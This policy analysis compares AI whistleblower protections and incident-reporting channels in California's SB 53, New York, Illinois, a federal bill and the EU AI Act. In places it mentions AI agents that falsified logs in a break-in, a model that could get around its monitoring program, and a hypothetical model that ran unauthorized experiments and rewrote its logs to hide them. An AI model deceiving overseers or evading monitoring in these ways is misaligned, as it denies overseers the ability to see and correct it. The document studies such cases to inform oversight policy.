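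The employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that one of these is true. The think tank LawAI considers this standard friendly to whistleblowers (*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*). Luskin (2025) objects in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that a good-faith concern is not enough. Both points are fair, because an employee with solid grounds stays protected even if she turns out to be wrong, but an honest suspicion without such grounds would not be protected.

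It is harder to tell who counts as a covered employee. The Labor Code's wider definition of a critical safety incident includes model-weight theft that causes only property loss. LawAI points out that everyone who works on information security helps address that risk, so the protected group could include a substantial share of a laboratory's staff. On a narrow reading, it might include only safety team members who deal with catastrophic risks. Until a court settles the question, an employee may learn whether she was covered only after the company has fired her.

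She can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee who has the authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem. She can also use the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline. Luskin found it unclear whether "the Attorney General" means California's or the federal one. Other provisions of SB 53 point to California's, and the federal Attorney General would count as a federal authority anyway. LawAI and Luskin note that a member of Congress might not count as one.

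Cal OES, state legislators and journalists are not on the list. A covered employee who sees a catastrophic danger but no broken law is therefore protected by the section when reporting it to the FBI, but not when reporting it to Cal OES, which receives the companies' own reports. LawAI calls this separation unusual. It also notes that the law doesn't explicitly protect disclosure to the public, even when the danger is imminent.

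A frontier developer may not make or enforce any rule, policy or contract that prevents a protected disclosure. A confidentiality agreement can remain in force for other purposes, but the company can't use it to stop a qualifying letter to the Attorney General. The company must also tell covered employees about their rights, for example by posting a notice at work or sending one every year.

### The anonymous internal process

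Large frontier developers must also let covered employees report the same dangers and violations anonymously within the company. The company must give the employee who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and response. It must also share the reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except any whom the employee has accused.

This could bring a concern to the board after a manager had suppressed it. An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the process, but section 1107.1 forbids retaliation only if she had reasonable cause. LawAI describes someone who reports in good faith on weak evidence and loses her anonymity. She has used the process correctly, but she may have no claim under that section if the company punishes her.

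She might be easy to identify, too. If a company opens the process only to covered employees, and only four of them worked on the model, the details of the report may reveal who she is. SB 53 doesn't expressly forbid the company from trying to identify her. It requires a "reasonable" process but doesn't specify who should run it, so a company could put its own lawyers in charge, whose duty would be to the company.

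### What a dismissed employee can do in court

Suppose a covered employee tells the Attorney General that her company skipped a promised safety assessment, and two months later the company dismisses her in a reorganization. She must show that her report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. That standard is much higher than hers, and the company holds most of the evidence about its own motives.

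She can also ask for a temporary order that might put her back in her job while the case continues. The judge must consider whether refusing it would deter other employees from using their rights, and an appeal by the company doesn't suspend the order. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her reasonable legal fees.

According to LawAI, the California Labor Commissioner can fine an employer up to $10,000 per violation for retaliation, compared with up to $1 million for other breaches of SB 53. LawAI expects whistleblowers' lawsuits for damages to be a better deterrent. Luskin is less confident because SB 53 does not specify back pay, compensatory damages or punitive damages, and she expects litigation over what a court can award. However, SB 53 preserves the remedies available under other California laws, which supports LawAI's view.

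### Other employees and dangers that are legal

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects employees in every industry who report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the law. They can report it to any government or law enforcement agency, to a superior, or to a colleague with authority to investigate it. They can also testify about it before a public body holding an inquiry.

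SB 53 made this older law more useful by giving developers new duties, which created new violations for employees to report. LawAI's examples of violations that any employee can now report include making a misleading statement about a safety framework, failing to publish a transparency report and failing to report a critical safety incident. A product engineer who knew that her company had skipped an internal-use assessment required by its framework could tell Cal OES or the Attorney General, even if her job had never involved assessing such risks.

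Section 1102.5's protection depends on a suspected violation of the law. If the company had promised no assessment and gave a powerful new model to all its researchers without studying the danger, it might have broken no law. The product engineer could then lose her job for warning the state, and the section would probably not help her. A covered employee could still report the danger, but only if she reasonably believed that it came from a catastrophic risk. LawAI observes that the wording suggests a risk of 49 deaths would not be serious enough, and it worries that people will stay silent because nobody can calculate a new model's possible harm so precisely.

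Sayidali and colleagues raise the same problem about the Hugging Face break-in. They write that it is unclear whether current law would have protected an OpenAI employee who foresaw the attack and warned the government. Section 1107.1 would have protected her only if she was a covered employee with reason to expect catastrophic harm, not just an intrusion into another company's systems.

She would have been in a stronger position after the attack. Once the 15-day deadline had passed, an employee who had seen the agents' falsified logs and had good reason to think OpenAI had filed nothing could have reported a suspected violation of SB 53. She needed only reasonable cause, so she would not necessarily have lost the protection even though there was real doubt over whether the incident was reportable. But she might not have known whether OpenAI had filed a report. LawAI thinks this gives companies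 a reason to tell their staff what they have reported, so that employees don't go to the Attorney General unnecessarily.

California courts also let employees sue over a dismissal that violates public policy. Luskin believes this gives AI workers significant rights without the burdens of SB 53. But the courts generally look for that policy in a constitution, statute or regulation, so an employee fired for reporting a danger that broke no law could still lose.

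### Contractors, outside evaluators and auditors

SB 53 does not protect whistleblowers who work with a developer but are not its employees. LawAI considers this a serious omission because companies often use contractors to test models for dangerous behaviour, and sometimes to fill management roles. A contractor who works full time for one company for a long time might persuade a court that she is really an employee, but an evaluation firm that tests a model for three weeks could not.

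A developer can retaliate against an evaluation firm by ending its contract, withholding access to the next model or suing for breach of confidentiality. SB 53 prohibits none of these, even if the firm reports only to the Attorney General. LawAI also found no protection for evaluation firms that take part in a government investigation.

Section 1102.5 may give an evaluation firm's staff some protection from their own employer. If the firm dismissed a tester for telling the state that a developer had broken SB 53, she could argue that the section covers reports about another company's violations. But the section would not stop the developer from dropping the firm, and that risk alone might lead a small firm with two or three possible clients to discourage her from speaking.

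The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects individuals, including contractors, from liability under trade-secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It doesn't expressly cancel their other contractual duties, and it doesn't apply when they report a danger that breaks no law.

Auditors depend on similar contracts, and so do researchers invited by a company to investigate an incident. If METR and Redwood Research had found evidence of a different danger while investigating the Hugging Face break-in, SB 53 would not have let them disclose it in violation of their terms of access. OpenAI's safety staff would have been freer to report the same evidence to the Attorney General.

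### Are California's protections an illusion?

*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) compared SB 53 with federal whistleblower laws for aviation, motor vehicles and railways. Those laws protect any employee or contractor who reports a safety hazard, whether or not it breaks a law. California's health care law even protects patients who report unsafe conditions. The vetoed SB 1047 would have protected contractors, advisers and board members as well as employees.

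These comparisons show convincingly that SB 53 protects fewer people, and in fewer circumstances. But a covered employee can report a danger resulting from a catastrophic risk before anyone has been hurt, so Winshell is wrong that the law protects employees only after harm has occurred. The mistake probably comes from the definition of a critical safety incident, since three of its four categories require harm. Luskin makes a similar mistake when she objects that concerns should not have to result in such events before an employee can report them. The definition helps determine who is covered, but it doesn't limit the dangers a covered employee can report.

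Senator Wiener told the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee in September 2025 that the bill was balanced and "light touch". He described his task as weighing public safety against innovation in the AI industry, and said he had followed the recommendations of the governor's experts. That claim is hard to accept on the scope of whistleblower protection, because those experts had suggested that policymakers consider wider coverage. In November 2025 he said he had no plans to update the law.

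LawAI offers a stronger defence. It concludes that SB 53 significantly increases the number of safety issues that employees can report, chiefly because every breach of the new duties is now a violation of law. The protection is real for a safety researcher who has evidence of a broken promise. The word "illusion" is fairer for a contractor, or for a product engineer worried about conduct that is legal. Either may see a notice about whistleblower rights at work without realizing that most of those rights don't apply to them.

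SB 53 may also leave employees exposed to financial pressure. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, told a US Senate hearing in September 2024 that departing employees stood to lose all their equity unless they agreed not to criticize the company or reveal the agreement. Winshell objects that SB 53 doesn't address such threats. A court could well decide that taking back shares because of a protected disclosure is retaliation. But SB 53 doesn't explicitly protect former employees, who often face these agreements, and a company could still argue that it may enforce a ban on *public* criticism.

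### New York and Illinois

According to Winshell, New York will rely on its existing whistleblower law, section 740 of the state's Labor Law. It protects people, including some independent contractors, who report what they reasonably believe is "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". Unlike the RAISE Act, section 740 already applies. It sets no minimum number of casualties, and LawAI notes that it covers significant harm to even one person.

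A New York employee must usually make a good-faith effort to tell her employer before she goes to a public body. The exceptions include an imminent and serious danger to public health or safety. Telling her employer first might give the company time to prepare a case against her before any official hears the warning. California has no such rule, so a covered employee there can go straight to the Attorney General.

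Sayidali and colleagues describe New York as the exception among states that mostly protect only reports of legal violations. Illinois has a similar rule. Since January 2025, its general Whistleblower Act has protected employees who report what they believe in good faith to be a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. That doesn't solve the problem for the outside auditors whom the new AI law will require, because they are usually employed by an auditing firm rather than the developer.

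California, where many of these companies are based, gives ordinary employees less protection than either of the other two states for reporting a danger that breaks no law. A researcher who moved from San Francisco to her company's New York office could therefore gain protection for making the same report.

### The federal bill

No federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers in general, as LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains. Congress has instead passed separate laws for particular industries, such as the railways. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act already uses a "substantial and specific danger" test, but it covers only government employees.

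Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced a bill to fill this gap in May 2025. The U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) had early supporters from both parties and went to the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), it would protect people who report security flaws that could let outsiders steal AI technology, violations of federal law in developing or using AI, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. They could report to Congress, the Justice Department or their own employer, as Legisletter's *S. 1792* summarizes it, and an employee who suffered retaliation could get her job back with double the lost pay.

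The bill would improve on SB 53 in several ways. It sets no minimum number of casualties or amount of damage, names Congress as a recipient of reports, and covers former employees. It would also void agreements that force whistleblowers into private arbitration, which SB 53 permits, according to Luskin. The bill also covers independent contractors, according to Luskin and Legal 500, although Sayidali and colleagues write that a later version added them.

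Sayidali and colleagues expect the danger test to work because courts have applied it for decades without waiting for a catastrophe. But an employee would still have to explain a specific danger, and a broad fear that a company was moving too fast might not be enough.

The bill has support outside Congress, including a letter from 22 groups to the committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Chuck Grassley's office. Its sponsors have also tried other ways to pass it. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The House passed its version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, but the Senate had already failed to open debate on its own version, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*.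 In late September, Grassley tried to pass the whistleblower bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. It was still pending in early November.

Another proposal, the Great American AI Act, is a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published in June 2026. According to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*, it contains whistleblower protections but would also, for three years, override state regulations aimed at AI development. Depending on its final wording, it could replace parts of SB 53, so California's covered employees would need to compare the new protection with the one they might lose.

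Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they seem eager to investigate technology companies. Unless the current Congress passes Grassley's bill before its term ends in early January, someone will have to reintroduce it.

### The European Union

European law covers more of the people who might have a warning, but it too requires a suspected breach. Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act has applied the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive to infringements of the Act. The Directive protects people who learned of a breach through their work, including current and former employees, job applicants, self-employed contractors, shareholders and the staff of subcontractors and suppliers. It also protects their relatives who could suffer retaliation at work. LawAI thinks that matters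 in the San Francisco Bay Area, where spouses often both work in AI and California offers no such protection.

The whistleblower must have reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and concerns a breach. "Breach" includes conduct that is technically lawful but defeats the purpose of the rules. The Directive then distinguishes three ways of reporting:

- She can report internally. The Directive encourages this where the company can deal with the problem effectively and she doesn't fear retaliation, but she doesn't have to begin there.
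- She can go to the authorities, either first or after an internal report. They should normally give her feedback within three months, or six in justified cases.
- She can go public if she has reported to the authorities and they have not taken appropriate action in time. She can also do so immediately if she reasonably believes that there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that the authorities would be unlikely to help or she would face retaliation.

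A whistleblower in Europe can therefore keep her protection after going to a newspaper, but section 1107.1 in California does not offer that protection. If she met the Directive's conditions and reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach, the company can't hold her liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement.

The Directive also helps evaluators much more. It protects an evaluation firm's staff, and can protect the firm from retaliation for what its staff report. It counts early cancellation of a contract for services as retaliation. If a developer dropped its evaluator after a tester reported to the AI Office, the developer might have to justify that decision in court.

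The AI Office opened a whistleblower tool in November 2025, more than eight months before the Directive began to cover the AI Act. People can report suspected breaches through it in any official EU language. The tool encrypts their messages, and the office can ask them questions and send updates while they remain anonymous. Anonymity was especially important before the Directive covered the Act, because people identified by their employers might have had only whatever protection national law or another EU law gave them.

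The Directive works through member states' national laws, so a tester in Paris could sue under French law. A researcher in San Francisco could send the AI Office the same evidence, but she would have trouble persuading a California court to apply European employment protections to her American employer. The tool therefore offers her secrecy more than legal protection.

The remaining question is whether the company has broken the law. The AI Act gives employees more to report than SB 53 does, because it requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate that risk. An employee who saw a dangerous model with poor safeguards could often report this as a breach of that duty. This would be harder with a model that had never reached the market, because it is disputed whether the Act applies to such models.

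The Code of Practice goes further than the Directive on dangers that break no law. Its examples of a healthy risk culture include not retaliating against people who tell the authorities about systemic risks from the company's models. But the Code is voluntary, and a dismissed researcher probably couldn't sue under it as she could under the Directive.

### The routes in 2026

A covered employee could have used section 1107.1 in 2026 without the public learning of it, so the lack of public cases is weak evidence of how often people have reported. Two public disputes at OpenAI show the limits of the protection.

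In January, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety, according to Sayidali and colleagues. OpenAI said that her dismissal was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. If she was a covered employee, her concerns qualified for protection, and she showed that they contributed to her dismissal, OpenAI would have had to meet the strict standard of proof. But even serious harm to children using a chatbot would rarely meet SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk. To be protected, she would probably have needed to suspect a violation of law, and the published account doesn't make clear whether she did.

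The other example is the public warning by current and former OpenAI employees that California's Attorney General quoted in his lawsuit. Section 1107.1 names him as one of the recipients of protected reports, but it did not protect this statement because the employees addressed it to the public. Starting on 1 January 2027, his office must publish anonymized information each year about reports from covered employees, which should give the first official indication of whether anyone has used this route.

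## Who sees a report once it is filed, and may they pass it on?

SB 53 requires Cal OES to review incident reports, but it doesn't require anyone to read internal-use summaries, even one warning that a company's newest unreleased model could probably get around the program that monitors it. The law sets no deadline for reviewing incident reports and doesn't require Cal OES to reply. The review duties in New York and Illinois don't cover summaries either.

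### Exemptions from public-records laws

Anyone can ask a California agency for its records under the state's Public Records Act, but section 22757.13(f) exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and covered employees' reports. The California Legislature justified the exemption by finding that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The exemption keeps the reports from journalists and rival companies, who could otherwise request them.

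CalMatters wrote in December 2025 that legislators and the governor would see the incident reports, possibly with trade secrets redacted. SB 53 permits but doesn't require officials to send them the reports, so a report could stay at Cal OES indefinitely.

The Illinois General Assembly exempted the same three kinds of record, along with unredacted audit reports and auditors' working papers. But its exemption for employees' reports covers those "made under Section 30", which doesn't deal with whistleblowers, whose protections are in Section 20. A court would probably treat this as a drafting error, though a company or journalist seeking an employee's report could try to exploit it.

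### What California officials may pass on

A public-records exemption generally lets an agency withhold a record from the public but doesn't forbid the agency from sharing it with other officials. Under a separate provision of SB 53, section 22757.13(e), Cal OES or the Attorney General may send incident reports and covered employees' reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. When doing so, they must "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security.

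This gives officials a lot of discretion. They could decide that a danger outweighs a company's trade secrets, and SB 53 doesn't give the company a right to advance notice or an appeal. They could also cite those trade secrets as a reason to send nothing.

The list of risks doesn't include exposing the employee who made a report, although the Attorney General must protect her confidentiality in his annual report on such disclosures. Other laws may protect her identity.

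The list of recipients also leaves out other states, foreign governments and companies that might be in danger. If an incident report showed that a model had found a flaw in hospital software, Cal OES would have no express permission to send the report to the hospitals. It could presumably warn them about the flaw without sending the report.

### Does silence about internal-use summaries mean prohibition?

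Section 22757.13(e) doesn't mention internal-use summaries. A separate provision requires Cal OES to take "all necessary precautions" to limit access to "only personnel with a specific need to know the information". It is therefore unclear whether the agency may ever send a summary elsewhere.

A company could make a good case that it may not. The next subdivision, on public records, lists summaries alongside the other two kinds of report, and courts often infer from such a difference that legislators left an item out deliberately. The company could also argue that confidentiality was part of the bargain, since the California Assembly's analysis records a late switch from public disclosure to confidential summaries.

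But SB 53 doesn't expressly forbid sharing, and courts must interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes. The need-to-know rule doesn't limit "personnel" to Cal OES's own staff. A complete ban on sharing would also make the law hard to enforce, because only the Attorney General can sue a company over a misleading summary, and companies send their summaries to Cal OES. If the agency couldn't show him one, he would have to get it from the company, and he might never have a reason to ask.

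The law is probably best read as letting Cal OES show a summary to state officials who need it for their work, including the Attorney General's lawyers. Its authority to send one to the Legislature or the federal government is much more doubtful. Arnold and Llerena find it confusing that some states restrict the sharing of what may be the best information they have on national security. A cautious official will probably follow the stricter reading, since a company is far more likely to complain that she shared too much than too little.

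Under the stricter reading, the Attorney General may forward a covered employee's protected report about a dangerous internal model to the federal government, but Cal OES might not be allowed to forward the company's own summary of the same danger. That would be odd, since the company's summary could contain better evidence.

The need-to-know rule could also restrict some incident reports, because it applies to "any reports related to internal use", which would include a report about an attack by an unreleased model during internal testing. But section 22757.13(e) expressly lets officials share incident reports, and that permission would probably prevail.

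### New York allows more sharing than Illinois

The three state laws differ in what they expressly allow officials to share:

| | California | Illinois | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Internal-use summaries | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Covered employees' reports | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Recipients | Legislature, Governor, federal government, appropriate state agencies | The same | "Other governmental entities" |
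| Risks to trade secrets and security | Officials must strongly consider them | The same | The office may consider them |

In Illinois, the need-to-know rule for internal-use summaries applies to both the emergency management agency and the Attorney General, which implies that the Attorney General may see them even though companies send them to the agency. The rule doesn't settle whether the two offices may share the summaries with the federal government, and the argument that they may not is at least as strong as in California.

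Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), the new office in the Department of Financial Services may share incident reports and internal-use summaries with other governmental entities at its discretion. It should weigh factors such as the severity of an incident, continuing risks and the need to coordinate with other agencies. It must also consider sending these documents to the state's Attorney General. The section doesn't limit "other governmental entities" to American ones, so the office could arguably send a summary to the EU's AI Office.

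Reports that New York's office sends to another governmental entity remain exempt from the state's public-records law, but New York can't control the recipient's records law. To withhold a report, a federal agency would have to rely on the exemptions in the federal Freedom of Information Act, which include one for trade secrets.

From 1 January 2027, New York could therefore become the way for summaries to reach the federal government. If a company sends similar summaries to California and New York, Cal OES might have to keep its copy while New York forwards its own. But New York's law may not cover an unreleased model that only researchers in San Francisco use.

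### The annual reports

From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the Governor an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Cal OES's entry in the state's register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no early filing in August 2026.

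The first report may contain very little. If no company reported an incident in 2026, Cal OES could aggregate only any public reports it chose to review. If one company reported one incident, the agency would have to remove most of the details to keep the company anonymous. The Hugging Face break-in could be missing, since a Cal OES official testified that it fell below the reporting threshold.

SB 53 doesn't require Cal OES's report to cover internal-use summaries, so legislators might learn how many incidents it reviewed without learning that several companies had warned about the same risk in their unreleased models. New York's office must also include in its annual reports, which begin on 1 January 2028, any information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. It could use that provision to describe a pattern across several summaries without naming companies. Illinois has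 a similar requirement, but its first report isn't due until 1 January 2029.

### What Cal OES can do with a warning

The Governor's proposed budget for 2026–27 included two positions and $618,000 a year for Cal OES to implement SB 53, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). The proposal described the work as setting up the two reporting mechanisms and didn't mention analysing what companies send. For comparison, the proposed budget included three positions and $668,000 a year for Cal OES to help cities and counties plan for household pets in evacuations. The Department of Justice, which the Attorney General heads, would get eight positions and $2.2 million in the first year to implement SB 53.

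Committee staff recommended in March 2026 that legislators leave both requests open. The figures show what the Governor thought the work required, and the agencies may have received different amounts. The administration also said late amendments were the reason earlier cost estimates for the bill left out the work at Cal OES.

If six companies each filed a summary every three months, two people could easily read all 24 that arrived in a year. Judging whether a company's account of an unreleased model is plausible is much harder, because it requires people who know how to train and test such models, and the companies are competing to hire the same people. Rishi Bommasani, a lead author of the California Report, told CalMatters that the law's practical effect would depend heavily on how the state implemented and enforced it.

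Cal OES has experience with cyberattacks and other threats to public safety. It runs the reporting portal through its California Cybersecurity Integration Center. According to state budget documents, it also oversees the State Threat Assessment System, through which local, state, federal and tribal agencies and private companies exchange intelligence. If a model attacked a power company, Cal OES would probably know whom to call in the federal government. These contacts are less useful for a gradual change inside a laboratory, and they don't give the agency permission to share an internal-use summary.

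SB 53 doesn't let Cal OES demand documents, inspect labs, fine a company or order it to stop using a model. The Attorney General has stronger powers, including subpoenas, but he needs a possible violation to investigate. If a company honestly reported a grave risk and had followed its own framework, he might have no claim under SB 53. He could have more to act on if the report were misleading, because that could itself be a violation. The Governor can proclaim a state of emergency when disaster or extreme peril threatens the state, but a warning about what a model might do later would rarely justify that.

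Illinois will have a steadier source of money because its emergency management agency must charge large frontier developers for the cost of administering the law. The agency could then hire specialists without competing for general state funds.

### Confidentiality in the EU

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information, including source code. They must also protect investigations, legal proceedings, and public and national security. A separate EU directive removes this protection from trade secrets in some cases, such as when someone reveals wrongdoing to protect the public interest. Article 55 expressly applies Article 78 to the information it requires from providers of models with systemic risk, including their reports of serious incidents.

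Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary, must keep it secure, and must delete it once they no longer need it for the purpose for which they obtained it. This protects companies but could make slow changes harder to see. The AI Office would need a continuing reason to keep a company's old reports in order to compare them over several years.

The AI Office can still share information with member states. Article 78(4) preserves authorities' existing rights and duties to exchange information and issue warnings, including across borders. Once the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems apply, a national authority can send the AI Office a reasoned request under Article 75 if it cannot finish investigating such a system without information about the general-purpose model inside it. The AI Office must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days, and the authority must keep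 it confidential.

Article 78 also allows the AI Office to publish warnings, statistics or general lessons that don't reveal protected information. But Article 55 doesn't require an annual report on serious incidents like the ones the American states must produce. Without one, outsiders depend on what the Commission chooses to reveal, and it revealed very little about the German wiki.

EU citizens and residents can request Commission documents under the Union's general access rules. The Commission can refuse if disclosure would harm commercial interests or an investigation, unless an overriding public interest justifies it. A journalist could argue that the public's interest in knowing about a dangerous incident outweighs the company's interest in secrecy. California's exemption covers every incident report and has no public-interest test.

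Article 78(5) lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities" outside the EU when necessary. They must first have an arrangement with the other country that guarantees adequate confidentiality, and the exchange must comply with international and trade agreements. Arnold and Llerena want the United States to use this provision because the AI Office may soon receive information useful to American public safety and cybersecurity. In July 2026 they wrote that governments still had to invest in a system for such exchanges.

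It is unclear who would receive the information. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's AI Security Institute have the expertise to understand it, but they test and study models rather than regulate companies. If the Commission read "regulatory authorities" strictly, it might have to send the information to a less expert agency.

### Where a warning can stop

Suppose a safety team concludes that an unreleased research model could probably disable the company's monitoring. In California, the warning might never leave the company, either because nobody writes a formal assessment or because the summary reduces the finding to a sentence about low remaining risk. If the company sends a frank summary, it may sit unread at Cal OES. An analyst who does read it can't demand the test results, and if she takes it to the Attorney General, he may find no violation.

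Arnold and Llerena expect the federal government to take the lead on serious national security concerns, partly because states often lack the resources and expertise. But the analyst has no clear permission to send the summary to a federal agency. She may send an incident report, though SB 53 doesn't name a federal office to receive it and can't require the federal government to respond.

In Europe, fewer people would need to forward the same finding. If it appeared in a Model Report, the company would send it directly to the AI Office. The Office can ask for more evidence, and the Commission can order changes. But a model that never reaches the market might not need a Model Report, so the AI Office might not hear about the finding. Even if it did, American officials would still need an arrangement under Article 78(5) to receive the finding, unless the company told them itself.

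## Would evidence of faster AI research fit any of these channels?

AI developers have begun voluntarily publishing figures on how much of their own research AI now does, and outside researchers have estimated how far this has sped up one company. The incident rules would almost never require a company to report such a finding. The company could include it in its periodic reports to California and the EU, but that would be largely at its discretion.

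### What developers have measured

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published on 17 September 2026, rates how much of the company's AI research and development is done by its AI model, Claude. It uses a scale developed by the research group Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop). Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Leading (AL4) means completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude at least "collaborated" (AL3) on more than 90 per cent of the work, doing large parts under close direction. None of the measured work reached AL5.

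Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks drawn from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). It sorted the tasks into 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and separate Claude models rated how automated it was. An outside auditor might rate the same tasks differently, especially when judging whether Claude led or collaborated, which depends on how closely someone supervised.

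The 26 per cent figure doesn't measure how much faster the research goes. If all tasks took equally long and Claude did its 26 per cent instantly, with everything else unchanged, the research would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). Any larger speedup would have to come from the work on which Claude collaborates, and a rating of who does the work doesn't measure how long it takes.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", a system that can complete clearly specified research assignments under human direction, including some that would take an experienced person a few days. OpenAI relied on its own measurements. By mid-August, its agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in the research organization, whereas before June their total had been lower than the staff's.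 But people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a human four to eight hours. Researchers were also running more experiments than ever, although OpenAI had much more computing power than in 2025, which may explain part of the increase. The company expected overall progress to lag behind these figures.

The closest thing to an independent measurement came from METR, which reviewed internal data and interviewed staff at Anthropic's invitation. On 5 November, it concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with AI probably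 responsible for most of the gain. In September, Anthropic had found no sustained twofold acceleration, but its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 that month estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, so the two findings are closer than they look.

METR's estimate depended partly on unreleased models. thezvi points out that an observer with access only to public models could have seen a single jump in capability rather than a lasting change in the trend. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had made the more general point in June that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, so the evidence has to come from inside the companies.

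Anthropic redacted much of METR's report, including the analysis of what might slow the acceleration and some of the findings that had most shaped METR's view of the risk. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. A confidential channel to a government exists for material like this, but neither account mentions Anthropic sending the unredacted report to a regulator.

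### The developers' own thresholds

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each define levels of AI research capability that call for extra safeguards or review. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed it, according to thezvi. McCandlish promised a report within weeks on where the company stood under the policy.

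The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model is "High" if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them, as they worked in 2024, a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It is "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research. One sign of that would be a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A company that had only doubled its pace since 2024 would be well below that rate.

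The September 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has two levels. A model reaches one when its use makes AI progress substantially faster than historical rates, and the other when it can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at comparable cost. A sustained doubling in the rate of AI progress could therefore cross Anthropic's threshold and one of Google's without reaching OpenAI's higher level.

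Crossing a threshold doesn't create a general legal duty to tell a government. Under its framework, Google aims to share information with governments if a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety, but Google judges whether those conditions are met. California can enforce only what a company promises in the framework it publishes under SB 53. For Anthropic, that is the Frontier Compliance Framework rather than the Responsible Scaling Policy, and it covers sabotage and loss of control but has no category for faster research as such. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework refers to self-improvement in its loss-of-control tiers. If OpenAI assessed an internal model against those tiers, it would probably have to include the assessment in its next summary to Cal OES.

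### One finding, every channel

Suppose a large frontier developer in San Francisco sells its models in Europe and has signed the EU's Code of Practice. On Monday 1 March 2027, it confirms that AI has doubled the pace of its research for three months. An unreleased model does much of this research, and nobody has been harmed. All three state laws are in force. The company sends the states its internal-use summaries every quarter, with the next due on 31 March, and it last updated its EU Model Report on 15 January.

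In a variant, the company also discovers on 1 March that the model ran unauthorized experiments, then rewrote its logs to hide them from the monitoring program.

| Channel | Faster research alone | Faster research and deception | Words that decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident report to Cal OES | Neither required nor provided for | Required by 16 March if every condition is met | "materially increased catastrophic risk" |
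| Incident report to New York's office | Neither | Required by 4 March on the same conditions, if the law covers the model | The same, plus "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state |
| Incident report to Illinois's emergency agency and Attorney General | Neither | Required by 4 March on the same conditions | The same as California |
| Internal-use summaries to the three states | Required by 31 March if the company has assessed the catastrophic risk; otherwise permitted | The same | "any assessment of catastrophic risk" |
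| Serious incident report to the AI Office | Neither | Not required unless one of the four listed harms follows | "directly or indirectly leads to" |
| EU framework | Update required if its forecasts are out of date, then due at the AI Office within five business days | The same | "kept up-to-date" |
| EU Model Report | Update required if the case for accepting the risk no longer holds; otherwise normally due by 15 July | Early update likely if a similar model is on the market | "materially undermined" |

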